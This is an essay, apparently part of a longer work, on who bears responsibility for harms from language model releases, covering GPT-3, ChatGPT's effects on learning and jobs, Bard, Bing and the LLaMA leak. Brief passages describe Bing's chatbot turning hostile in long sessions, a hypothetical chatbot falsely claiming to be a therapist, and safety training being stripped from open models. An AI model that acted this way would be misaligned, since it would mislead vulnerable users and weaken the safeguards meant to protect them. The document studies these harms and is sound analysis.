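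The API let OpenAI find the abuse and force a change, which it could not have done with a model running on players' own computers. But OpenAI acted months after giving Latitude access, and the remedy was a rushed filter on a system that can write in almost any style. OpenAI's review of new products had not prevented the problem either. AI Dungeon was about as open-ended as a product can be, and OpenAI had promoted it as a showcase even though it had itself singled out open-endedness as risky.

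### The warnings in writing

Brown and colleagues listed possible misuses: misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent student essays and pretexting (inventing a story to win someone's trust). They did not think unskilled or moderately skilled abusers were an immediate threat, because OpenAI's monitoring had still found no successful misuse and a bot that wrote nonsense even 1% of the time needed a person to check it. They expected this to change as models became more reliable.

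The GPT-3 researchers were more definite about bias because they had measured it. For 83% of the 388 occupations they tested, GPT-3 was more likely to continue an opening such as "The detective was a" with a male word. Adding "competent" before the occupation made the male skew stronger. The model disproportionately described women as "beautiful" and "gorgeous", and it used "violent" and "terrorism" more often with Islam than with other religions. The largest model did better than smaller ones on one test of matching pronouns to occupations, so size did not worsen every kind of bias.

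Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether developers should build such large models. They argued that text from the internet overrepresents young people, men and rich countries, and that filtering can make this worse. For example, a list of banned words meant to remove pornography also removes pages written by gay and transgender people. They recommended that developers collect only as much data as they could document. They also thought readers would treat fluent text as if someone were accountable for its truth, when no one was. As an example of the harm this can cause, they cited a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

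The paper became famous partly because of a dispute between Google and Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its AI ethics team. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Gebru for refusing to take her name off the paper, nine days before the conference accepted it. Google said that she had resigned. The published paper lists four authors, one of them under the joke name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In a talk later that year, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) credited seven people, including Margaret Mitchell and three whom the published version does not name. Under either account of Gebru's departure, Google could not claim to be unaware of the paper's warnings after the dispute, since some of its own staff had written them.

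In December 2021, researchers at DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned, published the longest list. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks and marked each as already observed or anticipated. The table gives a selection from all three works.

| Harm | Who named it | Date | How specific the warning was |
|---|---|---|---|
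| Biased output | Brown and colleagues | May 2020 | Measured in GPT-3 itself |
| Student cheating | Brown and colleagues; Bender and colleagues | May 2020; March 2021 | A few words in a list each time |
| Phishing and fraud | Brown and colleagues | May 2020 | Named, with the expectation that models would lower the cost |
| | Weidinger and colleagues | December 2021 | A model that imitates a relative and keeps up an email exchange |
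| Energy use | Brown and colleagues; Bender and colleagues | May 2020; March 2021 | Figures for GPT-3; an argument about who bears the cost |
| Extremist recruitment | Bender and colleagues | March 2021 | Message boards filled with invented sympathisers |
| Leaks of personal data | Bender and colleagues | March 2021 | A working method of extraction, which succeeded more often on larger models |
| Malicious code | Weidinger and colleagues | December 2021 | Coding assistants that make it cheaper to write malware that evades detection |
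| Surveillance and censorship | Weidinger and colleagues | December 2021 | Automatic sorting of text to find political dissent |
| Unsafe reliance on chatbots | Weidinger and colleagues | December 2021 | An invented chatbot that tells an anxious user it is a qualified therapist |
| Excessive use | Weidinger and colleagues | December 2021 | An analogy with video recommendations |

The warning about student cheating came true on a large scale after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. All three works named disinformation, for which the record so far shows many attempts but little measured effect.

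### Bias and energy use since then

Developers have since trained their models to avoid openly prejudiced answers, but this has not removed the underlying associations. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues tested eight models trained this way. They adapted a psychological test in which people pair words with social groups and found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The 2020 warning was therefore right, and the problem is now harder to see. How much the bias harms people depends on whether anyone uses the model to choose between them, for example in hiring, which is one reason it is hard to fix in advance. Participants in a workshop on GPT-3, described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), pointed out that researchers usually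 analyse bias in a particular use, and a general-purpose model has no single use.

On energy, Brown and colleagues reported that training GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with tens for GPT-2. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion calculations a second. They expected the trained model to use little energy, about 0.4 kilowatt-hours for 100 pages of text. Bender and colleagues replied, in effect, that using a model could take more energy than training it in the long run, and that the people likely to suffer first from climate change were getting few of the benefits.

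Both points have held up. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, while generating one page with GPT-3 used about 4. The comparison is rough because answers vary in length, but it suggests that efficiency has improved considerably. Total use has still grown. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected the amount to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI. Those figures include computing unrelated to AI, and no single release decision accounts for much of the total.

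### Harm without open release

Much of the argument over GPT-2 had been about whether to publish the weights. In 2021, researchers at Stanford University published a report on what they called foundation models, large models that others adapt to many uses. They argued that some of the most serious harms do not depend on open release. A government can build its own model to search for dissidents without anyone's permission, and outsiders may never learn of it. A company can keep a biased model private and still use it in a product that ranks job applicants.

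Harms from ordinary conversation don't depend on open release either. The anxious user in the DeepMind example is a customer talking to a chatbot on a company's servers, so a rule that cuts off abusers wouldn't help. The API allowed OpenAI to notice and correct such harms, but only if somebody looked for them.

### Whether a listed harm is a foreseeable one

A published list shows that researchers had thought of a harm, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely they considered it. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that further analysis was needed to establish when fraud, malicious code, surveillance and over-reliance on chatbots would each be a significant concern.

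Some entries also gave developers more to act on than others. Listing "phishing" as a misuse suggests little beyond the customer checks OpenAI already had. The therapy example is more useful because it identifies the user, the mistake and the reason for it. People respond socially to a human-like chatbot even when they know it is a machine, and they may trust it with problems it cannot handle. A developer reading this in 2021 could have had testers pose as distressed users and checked whether the model claimed qualifications or encouraged them to rely on it. But the passage names disappointment as the psychological harm and does not mention suicide, so a developer would have had more reason to run this test than to expect a user to die.

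Under Hand's formula, that may be enough. If testing for each of the 21 risks cost $100,000 (an invented figure), the total would be $2.1 million, less than the several million dollars GPT-3 reportedly cost to train. A small chance of serious harm would justify that expense, though no laboratory test can measure an effect on schools or jobs. None of the lists included the evidence about how likely the harms were that a developer would need to justify withholding the model for a year. Bender and colleagues rejected the excuse that a model has too many uses to think about. They wrote that developers could still study the people affected by the likely uses and hold a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine that the project has failed and work out why.

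Even a long list of risks will have gaps. Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out risks that depended on abilities several years away. Brown and colleagues' examples of misuse did not include the sexual stories about children that forced OpenAI to confront AI Dungeon, one of its best-known customers, a year later. By AI Dungeon's account, OpenAI had to change its content policy to prohibit such stories. OpenAI learned of that harm by monitoring how people used the model, which it had been able to do since the API launched.

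## ChatGPT in 2022: effects on schools and jobs

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free on a public website. Before then, most people who had used OpenAI's models had done so through other companies' products. Two months later, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to VentureBeat (2023). They included students doing homework and office workers drafting emails and code. If students learned less or firms hired fewer beginners as a result, many people lost out, but few could prove it, let alone prove that OpenAI was to blame.

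### What OpenAI thought it was releasing

ChatGPT was not much more capable than the models OpenAI already sold. OpenAI had fine-tuned it from GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3 that developers could already use through the API. The main change was that it held a conversation. As OpenAI (2022) explained at the launch, people wrote sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative answers from the model. OpenAI trained a second model on those rankings to score answers, and adjusted the chatbot to produce answers that scored well. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also taught ChatGPT to refuse some requests.

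OpenAI called the launch of ChatGPT a "research preview". For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it. They described the preview as a way to collect feedback on a two-year-old technology that they did not want to oversell. In the launch announcement, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense and sometimes followed harmful instructions, and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for useful reports of problems.

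The team held ChatGPT to the same standard as earlier models. Staff and outside groups tried to make it misbehave (red-teaming), and trusted users tried it early. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that GPT-3.5 also gave the unwanted answers they found, so the risk "felt fine". John Schulman, a co-founder, said the biggest worry was invented facts. Other models with that fault were already public, so the team decided to release ChatGPT if it was better than those models. Limited tests suggested it was slightly better.

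OpenAI had used similar reasoning about marginal risk for the largest GPT-2 model. That reasoning compares the quality of single answers and leaves out how many people will ask and why, both of which changed in November 2022. The feedback form had a related weakness. A student who hands in a good essay from ChatGPT has no bad output to report, and neither does a manager who decides not to hire a junior copywriter, so OpenAI could have collected feedback for years without learning much about either.

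Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected a large audience for ChatGPT. An article in The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2023), describes a betting pool on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and the service reached a million within five days. Staff had also debated whether to launch at all. In a podcast from OpenAI (2025), its chief research officer, Mark Chen, recalled that the night before the launch, while that debate was still going on, co-founder Ilya Sutskever put ten hard questions to the model and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said two more weeks of training might have produced a better model, but he was glad they had not waited because of the feedback they gained.

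Many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise ChatGPT had launched, according to the same article. Helen Toner, who was on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI at the time of the launch, told a podcast in 2024 that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She repeated this under oath in a video deposition that jurors saw in May 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). The trial was over Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, and the jury sided with OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict is weak evidence of how well the company informed its board.

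If managers thought they were adding a chat window to an old model, it is easy to see why they didn't tell the board. But board members, whose job was to ask about wider effects, then had no chance to do so. One of them might well have asked what would happen in schools.

### Galactica

Meta had released a language model called Galactica two weeks earlier, and it fared much worse. Meta had trained it on data that included 48 million scientific papers and advertised it as able to summarise research and write scientific code. Users soon posted examples of it confidently stating scientific falsehoods, some of them offensive, and Meta removed the public demo on 17 November. Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, called this behaviour "entirely predictable" in AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*. Meta had evidently expected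 it as well, since every answer came with a warning about unreliable text.

Ross Taylor, who worked on Galactica, later wrote that a team of eight was overstretched and released a demo of the base model "without checks". In the same comment, which Willison reproduces, Taylor says the team knew what critics might say but lost sight of the obvious under the workload.

ChatGPT invented facts, as Meta's Galactica had. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica did this less than other models, and that the gap between what people expected and what the research could deliver was too big. Meta had offered a tool for science, where a false citation is a serious fault, while OpenAI had promised little and had trained its model to be a pleasant assistant. Neither company had measured how much harm its model would do. Public reaction decided which model stayed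 online, and the public reacts to errors it can see in a screenshot, where slow effects on learning or hiring aren't visible.

### Did ChatGPT set off a race?

A common charge against OpenAI is that ChatGPT pushed other companies into releasing chatbots before testing them properly. The evidence is strongest for Google. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. The workers said Google had been cautious about putting generative AI into its main products, but by December 2022 its leaders had declared a "code red" and accepted more risk. Google scores its products for readiness in several categories, and Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told a meeting that month that 80 or 85% on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough for a launch, though child safety still required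 100%.

Employees who tested Google's chatbot, Bard, reported that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash. In March 2023 members of Gennai's team judged that Bard was not ready. Bloomberg's sources said that Gennai overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited "experimental" launch with better safeguards. Google also said that responsible AI remained a top priority. Even on Gennai's account, Google launched Bard over its reviewers' objection, three months after loosening its standards in response to a competitor.

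In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot used GPT-4, as Microsoft (2023) later confirmed. Within days users were posting hostile and unsettling replies they had received from it. Microsoft's first-week report, *The new Bing & Edge*, said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 a day, according to its update on the chat limits. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, said that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", according to Fortune (2023).

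Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) reported that others had found a complaint on Microsoft's own support forum about a rude and misbehaving chatbot called "Sidney", which Microsoft had been testing publicly in India. The complaint is dated 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT appeared. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam, summarising a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, reports that a test of GPT-4 in India bypassed a safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI ran together, and that OpenAI had advised against it. Microsoft says the companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 to review models before release. If both accounts concern the same test, as seems likely, Microsoft skipped a safety step before it faced competition from ChatGPT.

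OpenAI is also an imperfect example of ChatGPT's release leading companies to test less. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before the public launch in March 2023. ChatGPT probably shortened testing at Google and may have added to an existing rush at Microsoft. Nobody has shown that the whole industry tested less, which would require records of how long each company tested its models before and after November 2022.

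### Learning

The GPT-3 paper listed fraudulent student essays among possible misuses in 2020. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023 and reversed the policy four months later. In 2025 The Guardian asked British universities for their records and found 5.1 proven cases of AI cheating per 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 the year before. Proven cases of ordinary plagiarism fell over the same period, so some students had probably just switched methods. In surveys at three American high schools, Victor Lee, Denise Pope and colleagues found that about as many students admitted to cheating of some kind after ChatGPT's launch as before it.

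The warning about essays concerned dishonest students. A different problem, which the early lists barely touched, is that an honest student may practise with a chatbot and learn less. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in the autumn of 2023. In four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three conditions for the practice part:

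- **Control.** Students had only their notes and textbook.
- **GPT Base.** They could also use GPT-4 through an interface much like ChatGPT's.
- **GPT Tutor.** They used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold answers. Teachers had supplied the correct solution to each problem and notes on common mistakes.

During practice, GPT Base students scored 48% better than the control group and GPT Tutor students 127% better. In the exam, GPT Base students scored 17% worse than the control group, while GPT Tutor students did about as well as the control group. Many GPT Base students had just asked for the answer, although GPT Base solved the problems correctly only about half the time. They did not notice that they had done worse in the exam, and GPT Tutor students overestimated how well they had done.

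The experiment is good evidence that unrestricted help can harm learning, because it assigned that help at random. But it covered only one school and a few weeks, and students took the exam right after practice. GPT Tutor's hints prevented the harm, but a school that paid for it would have made homework easier without improving exam results.

More recent trials have found learning gains. Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard gave 194 physics students one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving. Half the students started with the tutor and the rest with the class. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports that the typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The researchers had carefully written the tutor's instructions, which included step-by-step solutions, and they tested students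 immediately afterwards.

In Benin City, Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank ran a six-week after-school programme in which secondary students practised English with GPT-4 under a teacher's guidance. Their *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025) reports a gain in English of 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The control group had no extra lessons, so part of the gain may have come from the additional hours. Google and the education company Eedi avoided that problem in a trial in five British schools, where human tutors supervised an AI model that drafted their messages to 165 students. These students solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, against 61% for those who had human tutors alone. The difference is small, and Google was testing its own product.

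These results are fairly consistent. A chatbot can help when it makes students do the work, but if it supplies answers on demand, it does their practice for them. All three successful trials had either a tutor designed for teaching or an adult in the room, and most students with a ChatGPT account in 2023 had neither.

Part of ChatGPT's effect on schoolwork is traceable to OpenAI, because the company chose what the product did by default, even though it could not control how students did their homework. In July 2025, more than two and a half years after launch, it added a "study mode" that asks guiding questions, which students can switch off. Nobody can trace national exam results to OpenAI in the same way, because American scores were falling before 2022, pandemic school closures pushed them down further, and students now have several free chatbots to choose from.

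### Jobs

Forecasts about work were vaguer. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues had included inequality, worse jobs and damage to creative work among their 21 risks. OpenAI's researchers published a detailed forecast only in March 2023, after ChatGPT's launch. *GPTs are GPTs*, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, estimated that language models could affect at least half of the tasks of about 19% of American workers. It counted a task as affected if a model could halve the time it takes. Affected workers might lose their jobs or become more valuable.

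In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used that measure to look for job losses in monthly records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of software developers in that age group was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and did not fall where people mostly use it to help them work or learn.

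Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, which could have caused a similar fall in junior employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared workers within the same firm in the same month, which controls for any shock that affects all of a firm's staff equally. The fall remained, and also when they excluded technology firms and computer jobs. Their method cannot control for a shock that affects only junior staff in certain roles, such as a firm deciding that it had hired too many trainees. Payroll records also don't show whether an employer used AI.

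In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini identified American firms that had advertised for staff to integrate AI into their work. They found that junior employment in those firms fell relative to other firms from early 2023, mostly because the firms slowed their hiring. The firms did not dismiss more people. However, firms that advertise for such staff may differ from others in other ways.

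Other researchers have found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to government records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found no change in earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect of more than about 1%. Workers reported saving around 3% of their time. The Budget Lab at Yale University compared how quickly Americans were changing occupations with the pace in earlier periods, such as the arrival of the internet. It found no clear disruption 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, and that much of the recent change had begun before the launch.

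These findings conflict less than they seem to. People aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so a large fall among them barely changes a national average. Denmark also has a different labour market, and its data ended earlier. Still, the American studies compare groups that could have diverged for other reasons.

The newest figures show a larger gap, but its cause is less certain. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to Axios's account, *1m+ missing jobs*, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people employers never hired and names AI as a possible cause. The 1.5 million figure assumes that hiring would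 otherwise have continued as it did before 2020, when interest rates were much lower.

The best evidence about OpenAI's own contribution comes from the first months after the launch, when ChatGPT had no serious rival. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelancers on the website Upwork who offered writing and similar services got 2% fewer jobs a month after the launch than those in less affected fields, and their monthly earnings fell by about 5%. Upwork clients can change whom they hire within days, so the timing of the drop is evidence that ChatGPT contributed to it. By 2025 employers could choose among many models, and nobody can tell from payroll data which company's model, if any, replaced a particular recruit.

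### Many hands and responsibility gaps

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called one version of this difficulty "the problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. If a student learned less mathematics, the causes might include the teacher's choice of homework, the school's AI policy or lack of one, the parents, the student's phone and the chatbot. The company behind the chatbot had researchers, managers, investors and a board, which had not been told about the release in advance.

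Thompson argued that individuals are still responsible, and that each should be judged by what they did and could have known. Responsibility of this kind does not have to add up to 100%. If a school leaves a gate open and a driver speeds past it, the school's carelessness does not halve the driver's responsibility. On this view, one can ask what OpenAI should have done in November 2022 without first working out its share of a national total.

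The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) identified a different obstacle in *The responsibility gap*. The operator or maker of a machine is usually held responsible for it because they control it. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither could predict, and Matthias argued that it would then be unfair to blame either. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, similarly told Heaven that the real safety problems of a deployed system are hard to anticipate.

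The argument that developers cannot predict their models' behaviour applies better to a bizarre reply from Bing than to a student's essay. When ChatGPT writes 800 words on *Macbeth* for a student, it is doing what its developer trained it to do. The uncertainty was about how students and employers would behave, and companies that sell ordinary products routinely have to consider how people will use them. A developer that cannot predict its model's behaviour is still responsible for deciding to release it to everyone at once.

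### "Someone else would have released it"

The facts partly support this defence. Microsoft was already testing its chatbot in India. Google had the technology but was holding back. Anthropic had trained a first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, as the company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). Somebody would surely have released a popular chatbot eventually, though it might have taken months longer.

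If a rival would soon have released an equally good chatbot, that reduces the harm attributable to OpenAI's decision but does not eliminate it. Suppose the rival's release would have come six months later, and that such chatbots lead employers to hire 5,000 fewer beginners a month (an invented figure). OpenAI's decision then accounts for about 30,000 of the lost jobs, however many accumulate in later years, plus any harm from giving people six months less to prepare.

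The defense that rivals were already moving fast also assumes that their plans were fixed. If Bloomberg's sources are right, ChatGPT changed Google's plans by prompting the code red, so OpenAI cannot fully excuse the release by pointing to how fast Google was moving.

Philosophers disagree about whether the defence would excuse anyone even if the facts were certain. Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, an unemployed chemist offered a job developing chemical weapons. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and work harder at it. Someone who cares only about outcomes has to say that George should accept, but Williams thought this ignored George's special responsibility for what he himself does. Derek Parfit (1984) rejected the defence on different grounds. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither person made a difference,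 yet together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. A release is wrong on that reasoning only if chatbots do more harm than good overall, so their benefits have to be weighed too.

### Benefits and choices

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the launch in The Atlantic's *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (2023). He said the company could have worked in private for five more years, but the public would then have had no chance to prepare for the shock. This is a serious argument, since schools did start adapting in 2023. But it fits awkwardly with the defence that another company was about to release a chatbot anyway, because the public would then have had its warning without OpenAI. The people who built ChatGPT also did not expect it to attract much notice, so giving a warning can hardly have been their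 main reason.

The direct benefits are large. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that it was worth $97 billion to American users in 2024, most of which the companies did not collect as revenue. Nobody has a comparable figure for the losses.

Even if the benefits exceed the harms, they may go to different people. Economists' Kaldor-Hicks test counts a change as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full, even if they never do so. A graduate who cannot find a first job is not helped by other people saving an hour a week. The release should also be compared with a more careful one. OpenAI could have included a teaching mode in ChatGPT, or warned education authorities a month ahead, and kept nearly all of the benefits. Bastani and colleagues'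 tutor used the same model as their plain chatbot, with better instructions. For school use, that was a cheap precaution against a 17% loss, and it would probably pass Hand's test. Preparing solutions for every subject would have cost much more, but instructing the model to offer hints first would have added little cost.

Users, schools and employers also made choices of their own. This point is strongest for employers, who are adults with access to legal advice and who decide for themselves whether to train beginners. It is weaker for schools, which can block ChatGPT on their own networks but not on students' phones at home. It is weaker still for students, because a teenager may reasonably fear getting lower marks than classmates who use ChatGPT. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a similar pressure among American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023).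 The average student wanted $59 to leave TikTok for a month while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, themselves included. Nobody has shown that chatbots work the same way, but if they do, widespread use is poor evidence that students are glad to have them.

OpenAI seems to be responsible for less than its critics suggest. It is reasonable to hold the company responsible for the product's defaults, for not informing its board or any schools, and for not studying a use that its own researchers had named in 2020. But nobody has the evidence needed to hold it responsible for 1.5 million missing jobs.

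### Proposed remedies

For losses too widely spread for anyone to sue over, people have mostly proposed funds, taxes and duties to monitor.

A fund could pay for retraining or support. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Such a promise is easy to make while the profits are distant, so it would need what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a costly signal, meaning that a company loses something if it breaks its word. Profits are also a poor measure of harm, since an AI company can change the job market while it is still losing money.

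Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US government program that began in 1962, paid for retraining when officials certified that foreign trade had contributed to a group's layoffs. Congress let it lapse for new applicants in 2022. Under a similar program for AI, officials would have to decide which layoffs AI caused, and employers have reasons both to blame AI and to avoid mentioning it. The program would also exclude the people in the Burning Glass report, who were never hired and so have no layoff to certify. Paying anyone who needs help would avoid having to prove that AI caused the job loss, but that is ordinary welfare and does not depend on who released which model.

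Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that governments might take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, estimates that the United States taxes labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%, which encourages firms to replace people even where machines are hardly better. A tax on AI revenue is simple to collect and requires no proof of harm, but it applies equally to a student copying answers and a pupil in Benin City practising English. It also misses firms that run free models on their own computers. Taxing labour less would avoid the first problem, but a government would have to raise the money elsewhere.

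A duty to monitor would require developers to study wider effects and publish the results. They already hold much of the data. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's economists and outside colleagues used software to sort over a million conversations without anyone reading them, and found that about 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching. Regulators could require such studies every year and give independent researchers access to the data. One objection is privacy, and another is that a company studying its own product may choose questions that make it look good. Developers would also need help from schools and employers, because chat records cannot show how a student did in an exam or who failed to get an interview.

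Releasing a new product in some regions a few months before others would produce better evidence of its effects, because researchers could compare exam results and hiring between the regions. People in the later regions would lose some months of use, and many would get around the limits. A developer with strong rivals would also lose customers, which makes a staggered release hard to do alone. OpenAI had no such rival in November 2022, when a staggered release would have done its business the least harm.

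## LLaMA in 2023 and later open models: releases that cannot be recalled

On 24 February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. OpenAI had kept GPT-3 on its own servers, but Meta sent LLaMA's weights to researchers whose applications it approved case by case, and it banned commercial use. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explains that few researchers could afford to train or run large models, and that this held back work on problems such as bias and misinformation.

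A week later, somebody posted a download link on the anonymous forum 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution called this the worst outcome, because any malicious person who looked for the model could get it while the general public still had little access. Meta replied that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and that it still thought its strategy balanced responsibility and openness. It later sent takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, which host code and models, according to OpenUK's *Meta and Microsoft Unveil the Next Generation of ‘Llama’* (2023).

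### What the senators asked

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a U.S. Senate subcommittee on technology law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" and appeared not to have assessed that risk. They asked nine questions, including how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, whether it had considered offering an API instead, and whether it had any policy on which models were too capable to publish.

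Hindsight may have influenced the senators, who were writing after the leak, but there were already reasons to expect one. Somebody had leaked Stable Diffusion's weights the previous summer, before their planned public release. A leak also becomes likely when many people have access, even if each is unlikely to pass the files on. If Meta approved 3,000 people and each had a one in a thousand chance of doing so (both figures are invented), the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. Vetting each applicant more carefully helps only a little when there are thousands of them, and Meta received more than 100,000 requests.

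The leak was foreseeable, but three months later nobody had shown that it had seriously hurt anyone. The senators reported that LLaMA would write a letter posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The actual uses they cited were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and Alpaca, a Stanford University chatbot that its makers took down after it gave wrong and troubling answers.

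Zuckerberg declined to comment on the senators' letter about the LLaMA leak but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI in general, although the senators had acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few large companies from dominating the field.

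### Llama 2

Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and use free of charge in research and commercial products. Meta (2023) argued that this would let businesses and researchers build on tools they could never afford to make themselves. It also argued that openness was safer, because thousands of outsiders would find problems and help fix them. Meta had commercial reasons too. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success, and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote after the leak that Meta was using open access to distinguish itself from its rivals.

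Meta did more to make Llama 2 safe than it had for LLaMA. It hired outsiders to attack the model, banned harmful uses in its licence and wrote a guide for companies building on it. The technical paper, *Llama 2* (2023), acknowledges that people might use chatbots to look for information on bioterrorism or cybercrime, and says that Meta tuned the model to avoid these subjects. On one test, this tuning cut the largest version's share of toxic answers from about 25% to 0.01%.

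However, Meta also published the untuned version, so a malicious user did not have to remove any safeguards. The paper advised users of that version to be "particularly cautious". Researchers and companies had good reasons to want it, since it is easier to adapt to new purposes. But Meta can't have expected the tuning to stop anyone determined to misuse the model.

### Why nobody can take the weights back

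After Bing's chatbot began giving hostile replies, Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days. A developer that finds a fault in an open model can publish a corrected version, but anyone with a copy of the faulty one can keep using it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer can ask websites to stop distributing a model but cannot revoke existing copies.

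Safety training offers little protection once a model's weights are public. Researchers have repeatedly found that people can remove it from open models, usually without losing the model's other abilities. Altered versions of many open models are already online. Some serve a decent purpose. For example, Perplexity, an American search company, published a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that answers questions on topics the Chinese government censors.

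This loss of control also makes open models useful. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and speakers of a neglected language can train one to serve them better. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at 2024 prices, but anyone, including criminals, can download them for free.

### Measuring marginal risk

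A list of what an open model can do is a poor measure of its danger if people could already do the same things. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what already exists. Phishing, in which a criminal sends a message to trick someone into giving up money or a password, illustrates the steps.

1. **Name the threat.** The analyst says who would misuse the model and how. Here it might be a small gang with little technical skill that uses a model to write a personal email to each victim.
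2. **Measure the existing risk.** Criminals sent phishing emails long before language models, so the analyst needs to know how many people already lose money to them.
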